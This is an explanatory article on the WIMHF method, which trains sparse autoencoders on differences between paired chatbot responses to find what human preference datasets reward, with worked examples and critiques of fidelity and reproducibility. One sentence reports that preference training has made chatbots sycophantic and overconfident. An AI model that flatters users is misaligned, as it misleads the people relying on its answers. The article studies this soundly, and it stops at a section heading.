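# Using sparse autoencoders to discover what human preference data rewards

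## What preference data records and what it leaves out

Chatbot developers collect preference data to learn which answers people like. An annotator, who may be a paid rater, a chatbot user or a voter on a forum, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and a label for the choice form a preference pair, and a preference dataset holds thousands or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. Developers then train a language model to produce responses like the chosen ones, a step called preference finetuning.

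The label carries very little information. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) reproduce two responses to a user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. One recommends a classic black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie. The other emphasizes sustainability and suggests renting or thrift shopping. The annotator chose the first response.

The annotator could have made that choice for any of several reasons. They may dislike talk of the environment, or have no view on it and simply want the name of an outfit. They may have found the second response preachy, or think second-hand clothes are wrong for the occasion. The label is the same in every case, but learning each reason would lead to a different chatbot. A model that learned to avoid talk of the environment would do so even with users who ask about it, while one that learned that users want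 the name of an outfit would answer the question.

The pair comes from Community Alignment, a dataset released by Meta researchers. It goes further than most in recording the reasons for people's choices, and 44% of its annotations include a written explanation (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). These explanations help, but they are often brief, and people are poor at describing their own reasoning.

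More basically, a label may not reflect a preference at all. In *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers with no real opinion behind them), constructed preferences (opinions that people form only because someone asked) and measurement artifacts. They suggest that current practice may treat noise as signal. Any method that works from the labels can find regularities in what annotators chose, but those regularities may not reflect the annotators' values.

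### From choices to a trained model

Preference finetuning often goes through a reward model, which is a model that gives each response a score. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, set out the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $p$ and responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that the annotator chooses $r_A$ is

$$\Pr(r_A \succ r_B \mid p) = \sigma\big(R(p, r_A) - R(p, r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

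where $R$ is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts $R$ until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible.

The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. In both cases, the finished chatbot can pick up whatever traits tend to separate chosen from rejected responses, including traits that no annotator meant to encourage. Earlier studies traced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence to this kind of training.

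A reward model can predict choices well without explaining them. Suppose it scores the tuxedo response at 2.1 and the thrift-shop response at 0.4. It has predicted the annotator's choice correctly, but the scores are consistent with all the reasons above. Its raw internals don't help much either, since the reward models that Movva and colleagues trained for comparison have about three billion parameters. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues address the same problem by trying to make the reward model itself readable. The alternative is to examine the preference data used to train it.

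### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues begin by writing down how a preference dataset comes about. With $y = 1$ when the annotator prefers $r_A$ and $y = 0$ when the annotator prefers $r_B$, the probability of a complete record splits into three factors:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \underbrace{\Pr(p)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)}_{\text{responses}} \cdot \underbrace{\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)}_{\text{labels}}$$

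The prompt distribution covers what people ask, and in many datasets the annotators write the prompts themselves. The response distribution covers which responses appear side by side, and a language model usually generates them. The label distribution covers which response the annotator picks, given the prompt and both responses.

This split gives two notions of preference. A measurable preference is a way in which paired responses differ, so the dataset could reveal a preference about it. It depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check for it before paying for labels. An expressed preference is a feature that statistically predicts which response the annotator chose, so finding one requires the labels.

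A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let $s(r)$ be 1 for a response with a secular outlook and 0 for one with a traditional outlook, and suppose that secularity adds an amount $\beta$ to a response's score. Secularity then enters the Bradley-Terry formula only through the term

$$\beta \cdot \big(s(r_A) - s(r_B)\big).$$

If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the bracket is always zero and $\beta$ disappears from the formula. A strong liking for secular answers ($\beta = 5$) and a strong aversion to them ($\beta = -5$) then predict the same labels. Collecting more labels for these pairs would not help, because the two responses in each pair don't differ in whether they are secular or traditional.

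Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that generates the candidate replies hardly ever writes the religious one, annotators will rarely be able to choose it, and the dataset will contain little evidence that anyone wanted it. The example is realistic, because when Zhang and colleagues drew four responses at a time from 21 language models, most sets contained no response that expressed traditional values.

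If a feature has no visible effect on the labels, annotators may be indifferent to it, or they may have had almost no chance to express a view. A feature that differs in only one pair out of a thousand provides little evidence of what annotators prefer. Features can also be correlated. If every response that mentions sustainability also fails to name an outfit, the labels cannot show whether annotators disliked the mention of sustainability or the missing outfit.

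The prompt distribution also limits what preference data can show. If people choosing evening wear dislike sustainability advice, that is poor evidence of what they want when they ask about home heating. Movva and colleagues also caution that the features they find correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. These correlations are still worth knowing about, because a model can learn them in training even where the cause is unclear.

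### Embeddings, sparse autoencoders and AUC

Finding features without a prepared list requires a way to compare texts by computer. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI embedding model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives 1,536 numbers that represent how the two responses differ. People can't read that difference directly, because no single position in the list stands for a feature such as "mentions sustainability" or "names an outfit".

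A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates such a list into something closer to concepts. It is a small neural network trained to rebuild its input using only a few active features from a dictionary that it learns during training. Here the dictionary has 32 features, and on average about four are active for a given pair. This is like describing many thousands of pairs with about four words each, from a vocabulary of 32 words that you choose yourself. A sensible vocabulary would consist of the differences that recur, and training pushes the network towards the same solution. Each feature receives a signed number, its activation, whose size gives the feature's strength and whose sign shows which response it is present in. The labels are not used in this step, so the features describe measurable preferences.

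Once the features exist, one can measure how well they predict the labels. The usual score for predictions of a two-way outcome is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. For example, suppose an annotator judged four pairs. In the two where the annotator chose response A, the predictor had put the chance of A at 0.80 and 0.55. In the two where the annotator chose B, it had put the chance of A at 0.60 and 0.30. Comparing each A case with each B case gives four comparisons. The A case has the higher number in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

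Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Preference labels are too noisy for perfect ranking, since two people can choose differently from the same pair. Movva and colleagues therefore compare their features with a reward model trained on the same data, whose score they treat as an estimate of the best achievable.

### The seven datasets

Movva and colleagues analyse seven datasets that differ in who did the choosing and in where the responses came from.

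| Dataset | Who chose | What the responses were |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users of a public website that compares chatbots | Answers from competing language models |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Four answers from one model, prompted to represent diverse values |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Language-model replies in ordinary conversations and in attempts to provoke harmful output |
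| PRISM | Demographically balanced annotators, in conversations about values | Answers from 21 language models, four at a time |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | Forum users, through upvotes | Comments by other forum users |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More than 28 human annotators working jointly with AI | Answers from finetuned models of the Llama family |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Movva and colleagues do not say | Answers from the model under training and from other models |

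In preference data, "chose" can refer to quite different acts. Reddit labels come from vote counts, and users did not have to compare two comments side by side. Movva and colleagues keep a pair only if the winning comment has at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. PRISM annotators ranked four answers per turn, and the analysis compares the top answer with the bottom one when predicting choices. HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 annotated samples, in two parts with different instructions. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how crowdworkers selected the more helpful response in one part and the more harmful response in the other, so being selected in the second part counts against a response.

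The term "human feedback" does not quite fit two of the datasets. Ji and colleagues report that humans and AI jointly annotated PKU-SafeRLHF, which they credit with making the labels more consistent. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies the AI as GPT-4, which assisted 28 human annotators, and *CourtGuard* (2026) says it was used because even trained annotators were inconsistent. Two language models also wrote 77.6% of the prompts. A pattern in the PKU labels may therefore reflect GPT-4's habits as well as human taste, and the labels may be more consistent partly because they leave out real disagreement between people.

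The Tulu 3 mixture contains preference pairs for training the Tulu 3 family of open language models. Movva and colleagues do not state who or what labelled the pairs, so results from the mixture are weak evidence about human preferences specifically. They are still informative about what a model trained on the mixture would learn to produce. Most of the paper's analysis covers the other five datasets, and the PKU and Tulu results are in the appendix.

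Before starting, Movva and colleagues also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may decide the label and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They removed non-English prompts too. This is a real loss for Community Alignment, which was built to be multilingual, because the analysis cannot find preferences that appear only in conversations in Hindi or Portuguese, for example.

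### Letting the data propose the attributes

Researchers who want to know what annotators reward have mostly guessed an attribute, such as length, style or sycophancy, measured it in every response, and tested whether annotators favour it. This works only for attributes that somebody thinks of in advance. Researchers would probably not have thought to test for advice about sustainable fashion, and attributes become harder to guess as preference data spread into specialised fields. Inverse Constitutional AI, a rival approach, uses a language model to propose reasons for annotators' choices. The SAE method tries to find the attributes in the data itself. It first extracts the recurring differences between responses, then describes them in words, and uses the preference labels only in the last step.

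The method grew out of a more general tool that Movva, Peng and colleagues described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained SAEs on text embeddings to suggest what predicts an outcome, such as which features of headlines attract clicks. Rajiv Movva and Emma Pierson then studied preference data in a poster, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* on 18 July 2025. The poster covered six datasets and reported that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that embeddings could predict.

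Smitha Milli and Sewon Min joined them for the full paper, which introduced the name What's In My Human Feedback? (WIMHF) and raised the number of datasets to seven. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) posted the first version on 30 October 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper for an oral presentation, scheduled for 23 April 2026.

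## Turning pairs of responses into a few sparse features

The first step of WIMHF trains an SAE on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}.$$

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes most of what the two responses have in common. If both answers are about evening wear, little of that topic remains, and the result reflects how the answers differ. Subtraction also discards information, because the gap between a very formal answer and a fairly formal one can look like the gap between a casual answer and a very casual one. This loss seems to matter little in practice. When Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' choices from both embeddings side by side, the predictions were worse than those from the difference alone. They also left the prompt out of the embedding because including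 it barely improved predictions on average.

Before subtracting, they randomly swap the two responses so that their order in the dataset carries no information. They also train on tied pairs, because these still show how two responses can differ. They train a separate SAE for each of the seven datasets, so each dataset has its own set of features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the 1,536 numbers in $e_\Delta$ into 32 activations and sets most of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the 1,536 numbers from the few activations that are left. In symbols,

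$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e_\Delta - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $\hat{e}_\Delta$ is the rebuilt difference, and the $b$ terms are offsets that training adjusts. Each of the 32 rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a detector: multiplying it by the difference gives one number, which is large when the pair differs in the way that row picks up. Each of the 32 columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction among the 1,536 numbers, and records what the feature adds to the rebuilt difference. The whole network has only about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

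The BatchTopK rule limits how many features can be active. Without this limit, the SAE would reconstruct each difference from small contributions of many features, and no single feature would have to represent anything specific. For each training batch of $B$ pairs, the SAE computes all $32B$ activations, keeps the $B \times K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. WIMHF uses $K = 4$. The limit applies to the whole batch, so a pair whose responses differ in many ways can keep more than four features, and a pair with nearly identical responses may keep one or none. After training, a learned threshold replaces the ranking and keeps the average near four features per pair.

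Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt difference, but it does so twice over:

$$L = L_8 + L_{32}, \qquad L_q = \big\lVert e_\Delta - \hat{e}_\Delta^{(q)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{e}_\Delta^{(q)}$ is the version rebuilt from the first $q$ features only. This is known as a Matryoshka loss, after the Russian nesting dolls. The first eight features have to do a reasonable job by themselves, which pushes them towards broad differences such as whether a response answers at all. The other 24 can then pick up finer ones. Movva and colleagues add that this mixture of coarse and fine features makes the result depend less on the exact choice of dictionary size and $K$.

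### A small example by hand

Take embeddings of only four numbers, and an SAE with four features of which two may be active. Let response A be the tuxedo answer and response B the thrift-shop answer, with

$$e_{r_A} = (0.3,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ -0.4), \qquad e_{r_B} = (0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.6),$$

so that $e_\Delta = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.8,\ -1.0)$. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder and decoder share the same four directions and all offsets are zero. The names are there for the reader's benefit, since the SAE itself produces only numbers.

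| Feature | Direction | Activation | After keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mentions sustainability | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2. Names a specific outfit | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3. Uses a list | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4. Has a cheerful tone | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0 |

Each activation comes from multiplying the difference by the direction, number by number, and adding up. For feature 1 this gives $0.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.1 - 0.8 - 1.0) = -1.0$. The minus sign means that response B is the one that mentions sustainability. The decoder then combines the two surviving features:

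$$-1.0 \times (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 0.8 \times (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.9,\ -0.9).$$

The squared error is 0.02, against a squared length of 1.66 for the original difference. Two signed numbers have preserved almost 99% of it.

This pair might be in a batch with two others. The responses in the second pair are near-duplicates, with activations 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Those in the third pair differ in every respect, with activations 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and −1.1. With $K = 2$ and three pairs, the batch keeps six activations. The six furthest from zero are all four from the third pair and two from the tuxedo pair, so none are kept from the near-duplicates. A rule that kept exactly two per pair would have kept two from the near-duplicates even though those responses hardly differ.

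The example also shows how the Matryoshka loss orders features. Suppose the shorter prefix contains only the first feature. Rebuilding the tuxedo pair from "mentions sustainability" alone leaves an error of 0.66, and the total loss is $0.66 + 0.02 = 0.68$. If "names a specific outfit" came first instead, the total would be $1.02 + 0.02 = 1.04$. Training therefore moves the features that explain the most across the dataset towards the front.

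### Why a feature needs a sign

Most SAEs pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. That makes sense for a single text, where a concept is either present to some degree or absent. But with a difference between two texts, the concept may be stronger in A, stronger in B, or equally strong in both.

ReLU would merge two of these cases because it replaces negative values with zero. In the tuxedo pair, the −1.0 for sustainability would become 0, the same value as when neither response mentions the subject. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU compensated by learning redundant pairs of features, one for a concept in response A and another for the same concept in response B. In the worst case, a dictionary of 32 features would then cover only 16 concepts.

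They removed the ReLU, so activations can be negative. Swapping the two responses reverses every sign in $e_\Delta$ and, apart from the offsets, every sign in $z$, so one feature can represent a difference in either direction. BatchTopK must then keep the activations furthest from zero, as in the example above, because ranking by signed value would discard nearly all the negative ones.

### Why only 32 features

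SAEs usually have far larger dictionaries than WIMHF's. Researchers mostly train them on the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes as it reads each token (a word or part of a word). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, and larger ones exist. Such an SAE has to cover anything that might appear in a huge collection of text, while a WIMHF dictionary only has to cover the ways two answers to the same question tend to differ within one dataset. Movva and colleagues find that there are few of these.

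Because its dictionary is small, WIMHF resembles an older technique, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an ordinary autoencoder with fewer features than inputs compresses data much as PCA does. An SAE with 32 features cannot rebuild the differences more accurately than PCA with 32 components, because PCA gives the smallest possible error for that number of directions. Using an SAE trades some accuracy for sparsity, in the hope that a feature which switches on for only a minority of pairs will correspond to one recognisable difference.

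Movva and colleagues tested dictionary sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128, and counted the features that were both high-fidelity and non-redundant. A feature was high-fidelity if a language model could reproduce its activations better than chance from its written description alone, and non-redundant if it was distinct from the other features. Averaged over the seven datasets, 39.3% of features met both criteria at a size of 32, and 29.2% at 128. The larger dictionaries did not improve the AUC for predicting annotators' choices.

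These figures support the default of 32 less firmly than they appear to, because the number of features rises from about 13 at a size of 32 to about 37 at 128 (29.2%), even though the percentage falls. On Community Alignment, the dictionary of 32 gave 24 distinct features and the dictionary of 128 gave 72, so at least 48 describable differences in that dataset are missing from the default list or merged into broader entries. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice of size as a judgement call. They suggest a larger dictionary for datasets with more varied prompts and responses, and a larger $K$ when responses are long.

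The flat AUC is also inconclusive, because AUC is insensitive to rare features. If a feature occurs in one pair out of a hundred and decides the choice every time, adding it to the predictor could raise the AUC by about 0.01 at most. A developer can ignore such a feature when summarizing what annotators reward, but not when looking for a rare and harmful preference. With 32 features, a preference's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is absent from the data.

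### Comparison with simpler decompositions

Since PCA compresses better, the case for the SAE depends on whether its features are easier to understand. Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with each of two alternatives and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. One alternative used the 32 positions of the embedding that vary most from pair to pair, and the other used the top 32 principal components. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

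| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | High-fidelity | High-fidelity and non-redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Highest-variance embedding positions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

PCA does worst, even though it reconstructs the differences best. This is probably because each component blends several differences to account for as much variation as possible. If responses with headings also tend to be longer and more formal, one component may combine all three, and no short phrase will describe it well.

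Part of the gap may come from how the fidelity check samples pairs. It draws only from pairs in which a feature's activation is not zero. For an SAE feature, these are the pairs where it was among the strongest differences. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so its sample includes many pairs in which the relevant difference is negligible and a judge has little evidence to use. Neither alternative kept only the few largest values for each pair, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the SAE's learned directions from the benefit of sparsity alone.

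The paper's feature counts don't all agree. Movva and colleagues list 16 high-fidelity features for PKU-SafeRLHF, 19 for Tulu, 22 for LMArena, 23 for PRISM, 24 for HH-RLHF, 25 for Reddit and 31 for Community Alignment. These average 22.9, not the 19.6 given elsewhere in the paper. The ablation's 18.0 non-redundant features also exceed the roughly 13 implied by the dictionary-size test for the same setting. Movva and colleagues don't explain either mismatch, which could come from separate training runs or different cut-offs for redundancy. The SAE leads on any of these high-fidelity counts, but the exact number of usable features is uncertain. For PKU-SafeRLHF, half the features in the dictionary have no description that passed the test.

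### Where the design came from

WIMHF adapts HypotheSAEs, an earlier tool by Movva and colleagues for finding what predicts an outcome. HypotheSAEs selects the SAE features that best predict the outcome, then uses a language model to describe them. On three real tasks (predicting clicks on headlines, the party of a speaker in Congress, and restaurant ratings), 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors, compared with 24 for the best rival method.

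The paper on HypotheSAEs also gives a mathematical reason for working in this order. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active for a text, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the written description applies to that text, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. Define the separation score $S(Z)$ as the gap between the average outcome when $Z = 1$ and the average outcome when $Z = 0$, ignoring its sign, and define $S(\hat{Z})$ in the same way. Then

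$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

Recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies. Suppose a feature separates outcomes by 0.30, recall is 0.90, precision is 0.95, and the feature and the description are each absent from 90% of texts. The right-hand side is $0.10 / 0.90 \approx 0.11$, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.19. So if a feature is predictive and its description is accurate, the description is predictive too. This means the method can search among features, which takes little compute, and use the language model only at the end. The result covers features that are either on or off, so it motivates WIMHF's signed features but doesn't strictly apply to them.

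WIMHF changes HypotheSAEs in three ways. Its SAE takes the difference between two embeddings rather than the embedding of one text, and it omits the ReLU. WIMHF also describes all the features before using the labels, so that it can list measurable preferences as well as expressed ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) instead changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs, conditioning it on background variables that a researcher supplies.

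*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses an SAE to analyse text, but it takes an existing one rather than training one on the data it studies. The company Goodfire trained this SAE on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, as the model processed a million chatbot conversations. The SAE's dictionary has 65,536 features. To analyse a document, Jiang and colleagues run it through Llama and record each feature's highest activation across all tokens. Llama is only used to process the text, so any model or person could have written the document.

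WIMHF takes the difference between the two responses in each pair and then looks for features in it, whereas Jiang and colleagues extract features from every document and then compare how often each one occurs in two whole collections. They found, for instance, that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models.

A ready-made dictionary is the same for every dataset, so results can be compared directly, whereas WIMHF learns a separate dictionary for each dataset and needs a further step to compare them. The ready-made dictionary is also larger, so it can pick up very specific patterns. In the post-training data for Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that mathematics prompts in a particular format led to responses containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". WIMHF would be unlikely to find this, because Movva and colleagues removed mathematics questions.

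The disadvantage of using an existing SAE is that someone else has decided which features it contains. Only 61,521 of Goodfire's 65,536 features have descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones. That would be a serious gap in a study of HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs differ in whether a response is harmful. An SAE trained on the preference data doesn't have this gap, and its 32 features are few enough for a person to read.

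### Whether a second run would find the same features

SAE training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If a new seed gave a different list of features, a developer could not tell whether a feature described the data or resulted from chance in one run.

Movva and colleagues checked this on HH-RLHF. They trained two SAEs with different seeds and paired each feature in one run with the feature in the other run whose written description was most similar. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a very similar counterpart, and they print five matched pairs. They repeated the procedure with a different embedding model, based on ModernBERT, and print five more pairs.

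Some of the matches are close. For example, a feature for refusing to provide insulting or harmful content has a counterpart for refusing harmful, offensive or policy-violating content. Other matches lose an important distinction. In the embedding-model check, one feature describes refusing to give instructions for a harmful or rude action, but its counterpart describes brief answers that lack detail, which could apply to any unhelpful answer. A developer would want to treat these two features very differently.

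Ten examples from one dataset cannot show how common such mismatches are, and Movva and colleagues give no overall score. Their matching procedure also returns the nearest counterpart, however distant. Many HH-RLHF features describe some way of not answering, such as refusing, deflecting or asking for clarification, so two random descriptions from that dataset may already sound alike. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* makes the general case for comparing similarity scores with a baseline. In its experiments with limited computing power, an SAE's reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity between runs stayed within 1.5% of the level expected from random dictionaries.

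Studies of SAEs trained on language models' activations compare features by their directions in the decoder, which is a stricter test than comparing descriptions. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the small language model GPT-2, changing only the seed, and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never.

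The features that did not recur were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Switching them off degraded the SAE's reconstructions far less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the language model's activations in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region differently. Something similar could easily happen in HH-RLHF. One run might separate refusals from clarifying questions, while another might separate short evasions from long ones. Both runs would capture that responses differ in whether they answer, but a developer who read the two lists of features could reach different conclusions about what annotators dislike.

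The amount of training data also affects which features recur. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. After 5 million tokens, 67% of the features in one BatchTopK SAE had an identifiable counterpart in the reference, but only 2.2% had a closely matching one. After 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%, although reconstruction had come near the reference level long before then. In another of their SAEs, the counterpart of a feature for medical vocabulary was a feature for mathematical expressions and code, so finding a counterpart is much weaker evidence that a feature recurs than finding a close match.

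None of these percentages carries over directly to WIMHF, whose dictionary is at least 500 times smaller. HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 pairs, or about 5,000 for each of WIMHF's 32 features. The 50-million-token SAE had about 3,000 tokens per feature, so by this crude measure WIMHF is not short of data. The Matryoshka loss may also help, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a loss over successively longer prefixes made features more consistent between runs. But nobody has reported how often WIMHF's features recur under the stricter test.

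That test would take little computing power, because each SAE has only 100,000 adjustable numbers to train. A developer could train dozens with different seeds, compare their decoder directions, and list beside each feature the share of runs in which it reappeared. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Changes to training can improve that consistency. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tie each feature's encoder row to its decoder column so that their product always equals one, and they obtain more similar dictionaries from different seeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gain from small changes to a standard TopK SAE.

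## Putting each feature into words and checking the words

The SAE's features have no names, so in WIMHF's second step a language model reads a few pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature. Another model then checks whether that description fits other pairs.

Researchers often label SAE features this way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers collect texts that activate a feature, prompt a language model to describe what the texts share, and test whether another model can use the description to predict activations on new text. WIMHF applies the same procedure to pairs of responses, so its descriptions have to capture a difference between the two.

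### Writing the description

For each feature, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs at random from the top 5% of its activations. These activations are positive, so response A has more of the feature in all five pairs. They give GPT-5 the five prompts with both responses and tell it to note the most apparent difference in each pair, then find the one difference that all five share. The description must be concrete, unlike "is helpful", and must make sense for a single response, unlike comparisons such as "more detailed".

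GPT-5 always describes the feature in terms of response A. If response B discusses the environment in all five pairs and response A never does, GPT-5 should write "does not discuss the environment". Movva and colleagues generate five candidate descriptions, each from a different draw of pairs, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.

The instructions also contain three sample descriptions, which may influence the wording. One of them, "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing", appears word for word among the descriptions for PKU-SafeRLHF. It may well be accurate, since many pairs in that dataset differ this way, but GPT-5 could have copied the wording from the instructions instead of working it out from the pairs.

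### How the fidelity score works

Fidelity measures how well the description alone predicts the feature's activations. Movva and colleagues draw 300 held-out pairs at random from those in which the feature's activation is not zero. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, reads the description and each pair. It marks the pair +1 if the description applies more to response A, −1 if it applies more to response B, and 0 if it applies to neither. With $z_i$ for the activation on pair $i$ and $m_i(d)$ for the judge's mark given description $d$,

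$$\text{fidelity}(d) = \operatorname{corr}_{1 \le i \le 300}\big(z_i,\ m_i(d)\big),$$

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation.

Here is an invented example with six pairs and two candidate descriptions. Pair 1 is the tuxedo pair, in which response B suggests renting or thrift shopping.

| Pair | Activation | Mark for "mentions sustainability" | Mark for "suggests renting or buying second-hand" |
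|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Every column averages zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. For "mentions sustainability" this gives $2.1 / \sqrt{2.74 \times 4} \approx 0.63$. For "suggests renting or buying second-hand" it gives $1.9 / \sqrt{2.74 \times 2} \approx 0.81$.

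WIMHF would keep the description about renting, although it fits only two of the six pairs. Those two have the strongest activations, which affect a Pearson correlation most, and a mark of 0 lowers the correlation less than a wrong mark does. A narrow description can therefore score higher than a broader one that is closer to what the feature captures.

### What the threshold demands

Movva and colleagues discard a feature unless its fidelity is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. The correction is needed because 32 tests at the 5% level would produce 1.6 false positives on average even if every description were meaningless. It divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$. With 300 pairs, this means

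$$|r|\sqrt{\frac{298}{1-r^2}} > 3.19, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |r| > 0.18.$$

A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variance in the activations. The reported mean fidelity of 0.33 accounts for about 11%.

These correlations are easier to interpret in a simplified case. Suppose every activation is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the judge picks the right response in a share $c$ of pairs, the wrong one in a share $w$, and marks the rest 0. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, then

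$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{c - w}{\sqrt{c + w}}.$$

A judge that never marks 0 reaches the threshold by picking the right response in 59% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, while one that never picks the wrong response reaches it by picking a response in only 3% of pairs. At a fidelity of 0.33, these figures are 67% and 11%. The same score can therefore come from a description that is often wrong or from one that is accurate but rarely applies. The test rules out descriptions unrelated to the feature, but a description can pass without being good.

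The descriptions that pass probably score higher than the mean of 0.33. If that mean covers all 32 features, including the 12 or so per dataset that fail, and the failures score between 0 and 0.18, then the rest average between 0.42 and 0.54. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because three possible marks can't reproduce differences in strength. Movva and colleagues' lists of features omit individual fidelity scores, so a reader can't distinguish a description that barely passed from one that fits closely.

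Movva and colleagues point out that fidelity depends on whether the feature has a clear meaning, whether the description captures it, and whether the judge applies the description reliably. A low score could come from a problem with any of these.

### Pairs that the check misses

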